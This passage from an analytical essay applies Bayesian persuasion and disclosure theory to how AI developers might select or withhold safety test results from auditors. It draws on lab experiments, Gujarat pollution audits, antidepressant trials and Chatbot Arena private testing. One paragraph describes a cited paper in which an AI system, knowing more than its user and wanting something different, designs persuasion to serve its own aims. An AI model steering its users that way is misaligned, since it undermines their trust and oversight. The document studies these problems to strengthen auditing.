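No test can win approval more than 60% of the time. Averaged over the possible results, the auditor's belief after the test must equal its starting belief of 30%. The auditor approves only when its belief is at least 50%, so if it approves with probability p, its average belief is at least p/2. Since that average is 30%, p can be at most 60%. The developer reaches this limit with a test where every pass raises the auditor's belief to exactly 50% and every fail lowers it to 0%. Lowering it that far does the developer no extra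 harm, because the auditor refuses at any belief below 50%.

The test doesn't help the auditor. The auditor correctly approves 30% of the time and correctly refuses 40% of the time, so it is right 70% of the time. It would be right just as often if it refused every model.

Bayesian persuasion is itself a Stackelberg game with the developer as leader, and the auditor would do better if it could commit first. Suppose the auditor announces that it will approve only models that are at least 90% likely to be safe. The developer's best test then passes every safe model but only 1/21 of the unsafe ones. The auditor approves a third of the time and decides correctly about 97% of the time. The auditor has to keep its promise, though, because if the developer instead used a test that left a passing model only 60% likely to be safe, an auditor that cared only about this one decision would want to approve.

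Kamenica and Gentzkow think the sender's commitment is realistic in some settings. Major medical journals, for example, consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling any patients. Reed and colleagues recommend a similar but less strict practice for AI, in which developers would publicly register an indicative set of evaluation results that would signal a substantial rise in risk. This would make it harder to reinterpret a bad score afterwards, but it would not by itself oblige a developer to publish every test.

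Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating with a rational receiver gives the sender a higher payoff than commitment. In the approval example, a developer therefore cannot get a rational auditor to approve more than 60% of the time by hiding results.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies the model to AI, but the sender is the AI system rather than the developer. The system knows more than its human user and may want something different. The paper examines how much the user can still gain when the system chooses the persuasion scheme that best serves its own aims. In the approval example, the receiver gains nothing.

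### If an indifferent auditor refuses

The 60% approval rate assumes that the auditor approves when indifferent. This is the tie-breaking rule of the strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE) with the roles reversed. If the auditor refuses when indifferent, the developer's best test never leads to approval.

The developer can fix this by passing slightly fewer unsafe models. If it passes 40% of them instead of 3/7 (about 43%), a model that passes is 51.7% likely to be safe. The auditor then strictly prefers to approve any model that passes, so it approves 58% of all models.

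*Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) gives a sufficient condition for this kind of fix to be available. Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, and every action that is best for the receiver at some belief is the only best action at some other belief. Then the sender gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, however the receiver breaks ties. Almost all payoffs meet this condition. This condition closely resembles von Stengel and Zamir's condition for a follower's action to be an inducible response, with the receiver's beliefs in place of the leader's probabilities.

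In the counterexample, a judge can acquit a defendant, sentence him to life in prison or sentence him to death. The judge considers the two sentences equally just, but the prosecutor values a life sentence at 1, an acquittal at 0 and a death sentence at −1. If the defendant has a 25% chance of being guilty and the judge breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour, the best investigation leads to a life sentence half the time, which is worth 0.5 to the prosecutor. If the judge breaks ties the other way, the same investigation is worth −0.5. The prosecutor then does best by revealing nothing, because no evidence can make the judge prefer a life sentence to a death sentence. A developer could face a similar problem if an auditor were indifferent between plain approval and approval with conditions, and the developer would rather be refused than accept the conditions.

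With several receivers, there may be more than one equilibrium even without such duplicates. For example, two regulators might each approve a model only if the other does, so both approving and both refusing are equilibria. Some researchers assume that the sender expects the equilibrium that is worst for it. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (2024) calls this "adversarial equilibrium selection" and notes that the sender typically cannot reach its best value, though it can get arbitrarily close in the settings studied so far. A follower who insists on a strongly inducible distribution often faces the same limit.

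### When the developer can interfere with the report

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) weakens the sender's commitment. The sender announces a test, but the published result comes from that test only with probability χ. Otherwise, the sender learns the truth and publishes whatever result it likes. The receiver cannot tell which happened. For a safety report, χ could be the probability that an outside evaluator resists pressure from the developer.

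In the approval example, a developer that can interfere always publishes a pass. It can offset the auditor's suspicion by announcing a stricter official test. If χ is 0.8, interference alone lets through 20% of unsafe models. An official test that passes 2/7 of unsafe models brings the total to 3/7, so the auditor still approves 60% of the time. The official test has to become stricter as χ falls, and when χ reaches 4/7, or about 57%, it has to catch every unsafe model. Below that level, even a perfect official test cannot make the auditor 50% confident that a model with a published pass is safe, so the approval rate drops from 60% to zero.

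Lipnowski and colleagues prove that sudden collapses of this kind are common. Whenever the sender benefits from commitment, there is some starting belief and level of credibility at which a slight further loss of credibility greatly reduces the sender's payoff. This rarely happens at full credibility, so a developer that interferes only occasionally may lose little or nothing.

The stricter official test does not help the auditor in this example because interference exactly cancels its effect, but an auditor with more than two options may benefit. In the paper's main example, a government wants a firm to invest and commissions a report on the economy from its central bank. The firm can make a large investment of 2, a small one of 1, or none. If the bank is fully credible, the government orders a vague report. The firm then invests 1.5 on average and expects a profit of ¼, the same profit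 it would expect without a report. If χ is ⅔, a vague report can no longer persuade the firm to make the large investment, so the government orders a fully accurate one. Average investment falls to 1.33, but the firm's expected profit rises to ⅓. Similarly, an auditor that could also allow a limited release might get better tests from a developer it trusted less.

In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) model a receiver who sees what share of cases gets each grade but not how the sender assigns the grades. The sender can secretly swap cases between grades as long as the shares stay the same. In two examples, 30% of cases are good, and the best policy under commitment is again to pass all the good cases and 3/7 of the bad ones, for a pass rate of 60%.

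A used-car dealer would not stick to this policy. The dealer gets 2 from any sale, 1 from keeping a good car and 0 from keeping a bad one, so the policy gives it an average payoff of 1.2. If it fails all the good cars and passes an equal number of bad ones instead, it still sells 60% of the cars but raises its payoff to 1.5. Buyers expect this and buy nothing. For a school that gets 2 for placing a strong student and 1 for placing a weak one, the same swap would lower its payoff from 0.9 to 0.6, so it has no reason to deviate. If the sender's payoff doesn't depend on quality, swapping gains it nothing, and Lin and Liu count every policy as credible.

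A developer that expects to pay for accidents is like the school, since it gains more from releasing a safe model. But if the most dangerous models are also the most capable and earn the most money, the developer has the dealer's incentive to get those models past the auditor. An auditor also needs many cases to learn the pass rate, but a developer releases only a few models a year.

### Silence as bad news

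In the models so far, the developer makes a promise before it knows the results. Here, it already has a result, which it can withhold but cannot falsify. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied senders who must tell the truth but not necessarily the whole truth, as Kamenica and Gentzkow put it.

Suppose every developer has a danger score for its model, with all scores from 0 to 100 equally likely, and wants the auditor's estimate of that score to be as low as possible. If nobody published, the auditor would assume a score of 50, so every developer with a lower score would publish. The auditor would then infer that silent developers have scores above 50, or 75 on average, so those with scores below 75 would publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with the worst possible score has nothing to gain by publishing.

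If unravelling worked perfectly, auditors would hardly need disclosure rules, because developers would publish nearly everything and auditors could treat a missing result as a terrible one. Unravelling requires that publishing costs nothing, that the auditor can verify the results and, above all, that the auditor knows the developer has a result to publish.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose disclosure would affect the share price but not the firm's future earnings. In Dye's model, investors are unsure whether the manager has any information, so a manager who stays silent may have nothing to disclose.

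Suppose only three-quarters of the developers in the example have run the test, and the others cannot prove that they haven't. In equilibrium, developers publish scores below about 67 and hide the rest. A quarter of all developers are silent because they have no score, and their models would score 50 on average, while another quarter are hiding scores that average 83. An auditor that sees no score therefore assumes a score of about 67, and a developer with this score doesn't care whether it publishes.

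Hiding helps the developers with the worst models and harms those that never ran the test. The auditor treats a model that scored 95 the same as one that scored 67. It also treats an untested model this way, although that model's expected score is only 50. If the auditor knew that 96% of developers had run the test, the cut-off would rise to 83. The unravelling argument would hold again if the auditor could find out which tests a developer had run, even without the scores.

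*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) applies this theory to markets for AI systems. It observes that unravelling is often incomplete in practice, that developers can curate model cards and benchmark results, and that developers can profit from staying silent unless enforceable rules prevent it.

### The best of ten runs

When a developer can run a test many times, the auditor may know that the developer has results but not how many. Suppose a safe model passes the test 90% of the time, an unsafe model passes 20% of the time, and the auditor initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

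If the developer runs the test once and the model passes, the model is 82% likely to be safe:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82

If the developer runs the test ten times and publishes one pass, the auditor learns only that the model passed at least once. A safe model is almost certain to do so, and an unsafe model will do so 89% of the time, because the chance that it fails all ten runs is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or 0.107. The model is then only 53% likely to be safe:

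1 / (1 + 0.893) = 0.53

Both developers truthfully report that the model passed. If the auditor thinks that one run and ten runs are equally likely, its estimate is about 63%, so the suspicion hurts a developer that ran the test only once. A developer could get the same advantage as running the test ten times by testing ten private variants of a model and publishing only the best score.

The ten runs contain far more information than the one published pass. A safe model would pass about nine of them and an unsafe model about two, so an auditor who saw every result would rarely be unsure whether the model is safe.

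The auditor can also make selected results more reliable by asking for more passes. If it knows that the developer ran the test ten times, a model with three reported passes is 76% likely to be safe, and one with five is 97% likely to be, even though the developer chose which runs to show. But this works only if the auditor knows an upper limit on the number of runs. With a hundred runs, nearly every unsafe model would produce at least five passes.

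Selected results can even be more informative than random ones. *Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest results from a large batch with the same number drawn at random. Either can be better for the decision maker, depending on how the data are distributed. The University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* illustrates the question with an exam that lets candidates choose their favourite questions from a longer list.

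Selected results always give a better estimate than random ones if the noise in the scores follows a normal distribution. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one point. The highest of ten scores is then 1.54 points too high on average, but its standard deviation is only 0.59 points. A reader who knows that there were ten runs can subtract 1.54 and get a more accurate estimate than a single random run would give. The average of all ten scores would still be much more accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.32 points.

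The general condition concerns the reverse hazard rate, the probability density at a score divided by the probability of a lower score. Moving from a worse state to a better one multiplies this rate by some factor. Selection always helps if that factor grows as the score rises, and always harms if it shrinks.

With pass-or-fail tests, the difficulty of the test can determine whether seeing only the best result hurts or helps the auditor. In the example above, an auditor that approved after a pass and refused after a fail would be right 85% of the time with one random run, but only 55% of the time with the best of ten. Suppose instead that the test is so hard that safe models pass 20% of the time and unsafe models 1% of the time. The auditor would then be right about 60% of the time with one random run and about 90% of the time with the best of ten, because most safe models would pass at least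 once in ten runs and most unsafe ones would not.

A very hard test may therefore be a good defence against selection if the auditor knows the number of runs. Otherwise, the advantage can disappear, because an unsafe model has a 63% chance of passing even this hard test at least once in a hundred runs.

### When the developer also designs the hidden tests

In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025), a sender privately designs and runs some tests, then chooses which results to show. The receiver sees only those results and doesn't know how many tests were run, though it knows the probability of each possible number. There is often an equilibrium in which the sender does as well as it would with full commitment.

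In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the buyer wants to be at least 75% sure that it is good. A seller that could commit would design a test that passed every good product and a third of the bad ones. Now suppose the seller can always run one test and, after each test, has a 50% chance of being able to run another. In equilibrium, the seller uses a test that passes only a fifth of bad products, repeats it as often as it can, and shows a pass if it gets one. With these repeated attempts, a bad product has a one-in-three chance of passing at least once. A product shown with a pass is therefore 75% likely to be good, and the buyer buys two-thirds of the time, the same as if the seller could commit.

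The buyer's scepticism forces the seller to use a tougher test, but the extra runs cancel out the improvement. This is only one equilibrium. It requires that the seller can always run at least one test, and that the buyer can respond to unexpected evidence with an action the seller likes no better than the usual ones.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) reaches a less favourable result for the sender. The sender commits to one public test, as a drug company does when it registers a trial, but can then run more tests in private and show only some of the results. If the receiver knew the maximum number of extra tests, the sender could run and publish them all, even if they were uninformative, to prove that it was hiding nothing. This does not work when the receiver does not know the maximum.

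Suppose an auditor can refuse a model, allow a limited release or approve it fully, and the developer values these outcomes at 0, 2 and 3. The auditor allows a limited release if the model is at least one-third likely to be safe and approves it fully if it is at least two-thirds likely to be safe. The payoffs and thresholds come from an example by Dai and colleagues. If the model is 20% likely to be safe before testing, the developer's best public test leads to a limited release 60% of the time. In those cases, the auditor believes the model is exactly one-third likely to be safe.

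After this result, a developer that can run another test has an incentive to run one that reveals whether the model is safe. The developer can then publish the proof and get full approval if the model is safe, or say nothing and hope to keep the limited release if it isn't. An auditor that expects this will treat the lack of proof as evidence that the model is unsafe. If the auditor thinks half of all developers would have run the extra test, silence lowers its estimate of the probability that the model is safe from one-third to one-fifth, and it refuses release.

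Dai and colleagues prove that in cases like this one, no equilibrium gives the sender its full commitment payoff if the receiver is unsure enough about the number of extra tests. This problem does not arise in the approval example with only two options, because a model that passes already gets the best outcome and a model that fails is certainly unsafe.

The two papers differ partly in what they assume about unexpected evidence. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem lets the receiver draw any conclusion from a result it did not expect, even if that result proves the product is good. When they require conclusions to be consistent with the evidence, they need an additional condition. If the sender cares only about the receiver's decision, this is the condition Dai and colleagues use. Real auditors would presumably accept proof of safety, so requiring consistency seems more realistic.

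Seeing a developer's internal results could spare an auditor some of this uncertainty. Dave and colleagues say their simulation of AI companies could test several policies, including a rule that would make some of these results public, but they have not yet worked that rule out as a case study.

### Differences from false payoff reports

The theory of inducible distributions and the models of selected evidence differ in what the auditor sees, what the developer cannot do and how much the auditor believes:

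| Model | What the auditor sees | What the developer cannot do | How the auditor reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False payoff report | The developer's claimed payoffs | Act against its claim | Believes it |
| Bayesian persuasion | The test and its result | Hide or change the result | Allows for the test's errors |
| Weak institutions | The announced test and a result that may not come from it | Choose when it can interfere | Allows for interference |
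| Credible persuasion | A grade and the share of each grade | Change the shares | Allows for swapped cases |
| Disclosure after the results | The results the developer shows | Invent results | Treats silence as a possible bad sign |

A developer that lies about its payoffs can bring about any outcome that gives the auditor at least its maximin value, provided the auditor believes the lie. If the auditor is sceptical and updates by Bayes' rule, the developer can raise the auditor's belief that the system is safe in some cases only by lowering it in others, so the average belief cannot rise above its starting point.

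A sceptical auditor also has a better guarantee, because it can always ignore the report and so does at least as well on average as it would without one. In the approval example, this means being right at least 70% of the time. Unlike the maximin guarantee against false payoff reports, this one does not depend on how the developer behaves later. But it holds only if the auditor has a realistic starting belief and understands how the developer selects its results.

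Laboratory experiments have found that readers are not always sceptical enough. On that basis, *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) assumes that the receiver treats the evidence shown as if nobody had selected it. In its model, senders can suppress evidence but not fabricate it.

In the ten-run example, such an auditor would believe that a model with one published pass is 82% likely to be safe. Suppose the auditor gains 1 from approving a safe model, loses 3 from approving an unsafe one and gets 0 from refusing, so it needs to be at least 75% sure a model is safe before approving it. It would approve 89% of unsafe models and lose 0.84 on average. A sceptical auditor that knew about the ten runs would refuse every model, including the safe ones, and get 0.

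## Experiments: readers and auditors faced with selected results

In models of disclosure, readers treat a missing result as a bad sign. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do this in a laboratory game in which a sender could show or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about missing information unless they got repeated feedback.

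Developers can still gain by hiding bad results when only some readers are sceptical. Suppose again that developers have danger scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, that all of them have run the test, and that each wants readers' average estimate of its score to be low. Half the readers correctly infer which developers stay silent, and the other half assume that a silent developer has an average score of 50. Developers then hide every score above about 67. The sceptical readers correctly estimate that the hidden scores average about 83, but the average estimate across both groups is only about 67.

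### Varying commitment and the ability to lie

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) compared several of the models in one experiment. They recruited 384 undergraduates at New York University and made each one a sender or a receiver for 25 paid rounds, with a new partner each round. The figures here come from their working paper, and *Econometrica* published the final version in 2022.

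Each round used an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour of the ball drawn, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red. Before the draw, the sender announced how often they would send each of three messages ("red", "blue" or a blank) for each colour of ball. In some treatments the sender could secretly revise this plan after seeing the ball. The message then came from the original plan with 20% or 80% probability, and otherwise from the revision. In the remaining treatments the original plan always applied. The researchers also varied whether senders could lie or were limited to true and blank messages.

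The table shows how much information the senders' messages carried, measured as the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make. A correlation of 1 means the messages reveal the colour, and 0 means they are useless.

| Chance that the original plan applies | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender can only hide: predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Sender can only hide: observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
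| Sender can lie: predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sender can lie: observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

When senders can lie and the plan always applies, the game is the earlier approval example with different numbers. The sender's best plan is to say "red" for every red ball and for half the blue ones. If the plan will probably not apply, a rational receiver ignores the messages, so they carry no information.

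The prediction reverses when senders can hide the ball's colour but not lie about it. A sender that can revise its plan should end up revealing everything, through unravelling. But a sender that must keep to its plan can plan to send a blank message for every red ball and half the blue ones, so that after a blank, red is just likely enough for the receiver to guess it.

Senders moved in the predicted directions, but less than predicted. The largest discrepancy appears when the plan always applies. In theory, whether senders can lie then makes no difference, yet messages carried far more information when they could not. Fréchette and colleagues trace much of this gap to senders who ignored their power to commit. These senders said "red" whatever the ball's color if they could lie, and disclosed every red ball if they could not. When the plan had an 80% chance of applying, such strategies made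 up about 30% of those observed if lying was possible and 33% if it was not.

An AI company has more time and expertise than a student in the experiment, so it may exploit commitment better. Even so, the finding suggests that preventing false results may be more valuable than the theory of persuasion implies.

Receivers understood how binding the announced plan was, responding strongly to it when it always applied and hardly at all when it had only a 20% chance of applying. They also made mistakes. When senders could lie and the plan always applied, the correlation between the ball and the receivers' guesses was 0.22, while rational receivers would have achieved 0.34.

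The experiment also bears on tie-breaking, because real receivers did not switch to guessing red as sharply at 50% as the theory assumes. A sender therefore has to give such receivers a clear reason to guess red. Given how they behaved, a sender that could lie would have done best with a correlation of about 0.60 instead of 0.50. This means saying "red" for roughly 37% of blue balls, so that a "red" message is right about 57% of the time.

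When senders had little commitment and could not lie, their messages came close to full disclosure. This seems more encouraging than the result of Jin and colleagues, possibly because participants saw complete feedback after every round and the analysis used only the last ten rounds. The game was also simple, since receivers knew the odds, knew that the sender had seen the ball, and had only two colours to consider. Fréchette and colleagues cite field studies in which unravelling failed for food nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades.

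### Choosing from several results

A system card reports many tests, so a developer can be open about one danger and silent about another. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, Farina and Leccese (2025) studied a laboratory version of this choice by increasing the number of attributes a sender could disclose from one to two. Senders then disclosed more unfavourable information, because they expected receivers to become more suspicious of missing information, especially if they disclosed only one attribute. The receivers did not become more suspicious, and failed to see that they could infer something about one attribute from the sender's decision to disclose the other.

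If auditors read system cards in the same way, they would not be suspicious enough when a developer reports a good score on a cyberattack test but no score for biological weapons. The experiment also gives some reason for optimism, since merely expecting suspicion can lead senders to disclose more. This effect might fade if developers learned that their readers were not suspicious.

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) studies a situation closer to publishing the best of ten runs. Senders choose verifiable evidence from a larger pool, and the experiment compares the effects of selecting evidence with those of concealing it. Participants' behaviour matched the theory's main qualitative predictions.

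In *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence*, Degan, Li and Xie (2023) studied a persuader who wants a decision-maker to approve a project. They varied whether the persuader had private information it could use to select evidence, and whether the decision-maker faced a human or a robot. In their working paper, *Persuasion Bias in Science*, the persuaders behaved as the theory predicted, but the decision-makers deviated from it significantly.

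The laboratory evidence gives more support to the assumption that senders select strategically than to the models' extreme assumptions about readers. Readers allow for some of the selection, and they can recognise when a promise is not binding. But many are too trusting about missing information, particularly when they get no feedback or have to connect one omission with another. None of these experiments supports assuming an auditor who believes everything, as the theorems on false payoff reports do, or one who corrects perfectly for what the developer has left out, as the persuasion models do.

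### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied professionals whose reports had real consequences. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator, and they choose and pay the audit firms themselves. The audit firms resemble evaluators that a developer hires, and the regulator is the reader who has to act on their reports.

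The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly placed about half of them in a treatment group and changed the rules for that group in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an audit firm at random.
- A central fund paid the firm a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the measurements. Plants in the control group reported paying about 24,000 on average.
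- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the firms earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited a sample of control plants, so the researchers could compare reported with actual pollution under both systems. In the control group, only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter from boilers according to the audits, but 59% did according to the backchecks. Nearly three-quarters of the audit readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with fewer than a fifth of the backcheck readings.

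Across all pollutants in the control group, auditors reported about 85% of readings as legal, while backchecks found that 56% were, a false compliance rate of 29%. The treatment cut this rate by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at treatment plants than at control plants, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining the treatment.

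Pollution at plants in the treatment group fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was not statistically significant, nor was the rise of only 2.7 percentage points in the share of readings within the legal limits. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants.

The regulator's responses probably explain this pattern. Fewer than 10% of its responses to readings less than 1.5 times the limit were closure warnings or orders to cut off a plant's power, compared with more than 70% for readings above ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an accurate report. In Stackelberg terms, the plants responded to the penalties the regulator actually imposed, and accurate information changed their behaviour only where those penalties were severe.

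The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the treatment plants got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues find some evidence that the bonus mattered, since reported pollution at treatment plants jumped when it began, but they did not randomise it separately. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, a plant that can still choose its audit firm will look for a lenient one, and higher fees without checks would give audit firms little reason to measure honestly. They also warn that the effects might weaken over time if the backcheckers began to collude with the audit firms they checked.

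The study also found signs of selective reporting, which is a different problem from false readings. About 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a given year, although the law allowed the regulator to close them for it. Some had shut down or disputed that the rule applied to them. But the fall in pollution was smaller, and no longer statistically significant, among plants that did submit audits. Duflo and colleagues take this as support for the idea that especially dirty control plants were withholding theirs. Those plants also had the strongest motive to withhold, since the regulator saved its harshest penalties for very high readings.

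### AI systems as readers

No published experiment seems to address how people or AI evaluators interpret AI test results that a developer has selected. Two studies from November 2026 examine related behaviour in AI systems.

*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) tests whether AI reviewers rate a scientific paper differently when its authors admit to using AI. Saying that AI had helped with writing, code or research did not significantly change any reviewer's ratings compared with saying that no AI was used. There was some evidence of lower ratings when the statement named an AI agent or an AI author. The study is preliminary and uses only one statement for each level of AI use. It also tests the effect of what authors admit, so it does not directly address the danger in a system card, which is that the developer leaves information out.

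*Four Bridges* (2026) puts AI agents in a game where one of them knows which room is deadly and can warn the others. In the 79 runs where the informed agent was honest, many of the others doubted it. Claude Opus 5 expressed scepticism in 84% of cases and GPT-5.6 Terra in 60%. Agents that expressed doubt entered the deadly room 44% of the time, and the rest did so 21% of the time. The comparison does not prove that doubt caused the difference, and the agents could not verify the warnings as an auditor might verify a test result. But the results suggest that an AI system used in place of a trusting human reader could make the opposite error and doubt honest reports.

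A direct experiment would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give evaluators system cards built from a known set of results, vary which results appear, and ask how dangerous the model is. They could also test whether pointing out the gaps improves the evaluators' answers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format that shows how complete the reporting on a benchmark is and whether the developer or an independent party produced the score. The paper found that policy readers in particular wanted this information, but that doesn't show they would use it well.

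### Students, factory auditors and AI experts

Expert AI evaluators have some advantages over the students. They know which tests are usual for a new model, so they may notice when one is missing, and they can ask the developer about it. The stakes of their decisions are also much higher than a $2 prize, which should make them more careful.

But experts have less opportunity than the students in the urn experiment to learn from their mistakes. The students saw the truth after each of 25 rounds, while an AI regulator sees a few major releases a year and may never find out what a developer withheld. Jin and colleagues found that many readers are too trusting without repeated feedback, and this may apply to experts too. Experts also face uncertainties that the students did not, such as how dangerous models usually are and whether a missing result exists.

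The Gujarat firms resemble commercial evaluators more closely, because they had professional staff and clients they wanted to keep. Reputation might restrain AI evaluators more if there are only a few of them. Duflo and colleagues accept that a concentrated market gives auditors better incentives, but say that, judging by recent American history, concentration is not enough without regulatory oversight. They also say their results may not hold in other industries or countries.

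Measurement was also more standardized in Gujarat, which had fixed legal limits and set procedures, so an engineer could return to the same chimney and repeat a reading. AI evaluators often disagree about which test to use and how hard to push a model to reveal what it can do, so two honest teams may get different scores. Repeating a published test could still expose a false score, but finding a test that the developer left out would also require a record of every test it ran.

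## Observation: what was tested and what was published

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds an official record of the trials that companies ran on prescription drugs. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in applying for approval. It states in advance how it will collect and analyse the data, and it later submits the results, including the raw data. Researchers can compare these files with the articles that doctors read in medical journals.

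AI developers have no public register of this kind. Outsiders have reconstructed part of a record for one popular ranking of chatbots, but most studies of AI safety reporting look for gaps in published reports. A gap can have an innocent cause, so these studies are much weaker evidence of selective reporting than a comparison with a full record would be.

### Antidepressant trials

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004 with what journals had published. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers searched for a journal article on each trial and, if they found none, contacted the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter.

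The table shows what became of the trials. "Questionable" mostly means that the FDA judged a trial neither positive nor clearly negative.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of them apparently positive (94%). The FDA considered only 38 of the 74 trials positive (51%).

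Eleven trials looked positive in the journals but not in the FDA's files. In each, the drug had shown no significant benefit on the main outcome the company had specified in advance. Nine of the articles left this result out, and the other two emphasized a more favorable one.

Selective reporting also made the drugs look more effective. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's advantage over a placebo in standard deviations. The average was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the journals overstated it by about a third. The FDA's data gave 0.37 for the published trials alone. Unpublished trials therefore account for roughly 0.06 of the difference, and the way the articles presented their results accounts for the other 0.04.

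According to the theory of disclosure, readers should assume that an unreported result is bad. Of the 23 unpublished trials here, 22 were negative or questionable, so anyone who knew of an unpublished trial and assumed that it had not succeeded would have been right 96% of the time. A published success was less reliable, because the FDA agreed with only 37 of the 48 articles that reported one, or 77%.

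But someone who had only the journals would not have known which trials were missing. Statistical checks would not have helped much either. A common one is the funnel plot, which plots each trial's result against its precision and looks lopsided if small trials with poor results are missing. In *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, the funnel plots of the published data for the same 12 drugs are not obviously lopsided, even though two-thirds of bupropion's trials were unpublished. One reason may be that small trials were not much more likely than large ones to go unpublished. The median published trial had 153 patients, and the median unpublished trial had 146.

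Turner and colleagues could not determine whether the companies had failed to submit their bad results or the journals had rejected them. This doubt does not arise with a system card, because the developer publishes it without going through a journal.

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of their 30 trials positive, and the journals reported all 15 accurately. Of the other 15, the journals accurately reported seven as not positive and did not publish six. The last two appeared only in a joint analysis, which departed from the original plan for handling patients who dropped out and produced a positive result.

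For the newer drugs, 47% of unfavourable trials were reported accurately, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the update's slightly different count. Journal articles overstated the average effect by 0.05, down from 0.10. The overstatement disappeared when the researchers included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

Between the two groups of drugs, leading journals began to require companies to register trials in advance, and Congress required it by law. The update concludes that such changes probably played a major role in improving reporting, but that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought much of the improvement anyway. The improvement was uneven, since five of the six missing trials were of one drug, vilazodone, while the journals reported every trial of the two newest drugs accurately.

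### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which one AI model's chance of beating another depends on the difference between their strengths. The scores measure what users like, so a model that gives dangerous advice in a pleasant way could rank highly. The Arena is therefore useful here as evidence of how developers select results, not of how safe their models are.

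In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that developers could test several versions of a model on the site under anonymous names and then publish the score of only one. In a sample of about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, all in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that handle images. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 versions then made one model public, in second place.

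This record is less complete than the FDA's because it contains the number of tests but not their results. Singh and colleagues never saw the hidden scores, so they estimated the benefit of selection in other ways.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* first simulates a developer whose versions have an average score of 1200. It reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage, and about 50 points from testing twenty in another. These figures conflict, since testing more versions should increase the gain. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gain depends on how much the versions are assumed to vary, and that the researchers chose this amount arbitrarily.

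The researchers also ran a small experiment on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena pointed out that the margins of error overlap, so the scores are not evidence that the copies differ. That is true, but a developer that published only the higher score would still have gained 17 points and four places by chance.

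The size of the advantage depends on the number of votes. The copies' margins of error were about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, the standard error would be about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena estimates that a developer gains about 11 points by testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes. The best of 50 equal versions should score about 2.2 standard errors too high, so LMArena's estimate implies a standard error of about 5 points, which is plausible with that many votes.

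LMArena also argues that the advantage fades because users keep voting after a model's release. The selection does not affect these new votes, so a score raised by luck gradually falls to its true level.

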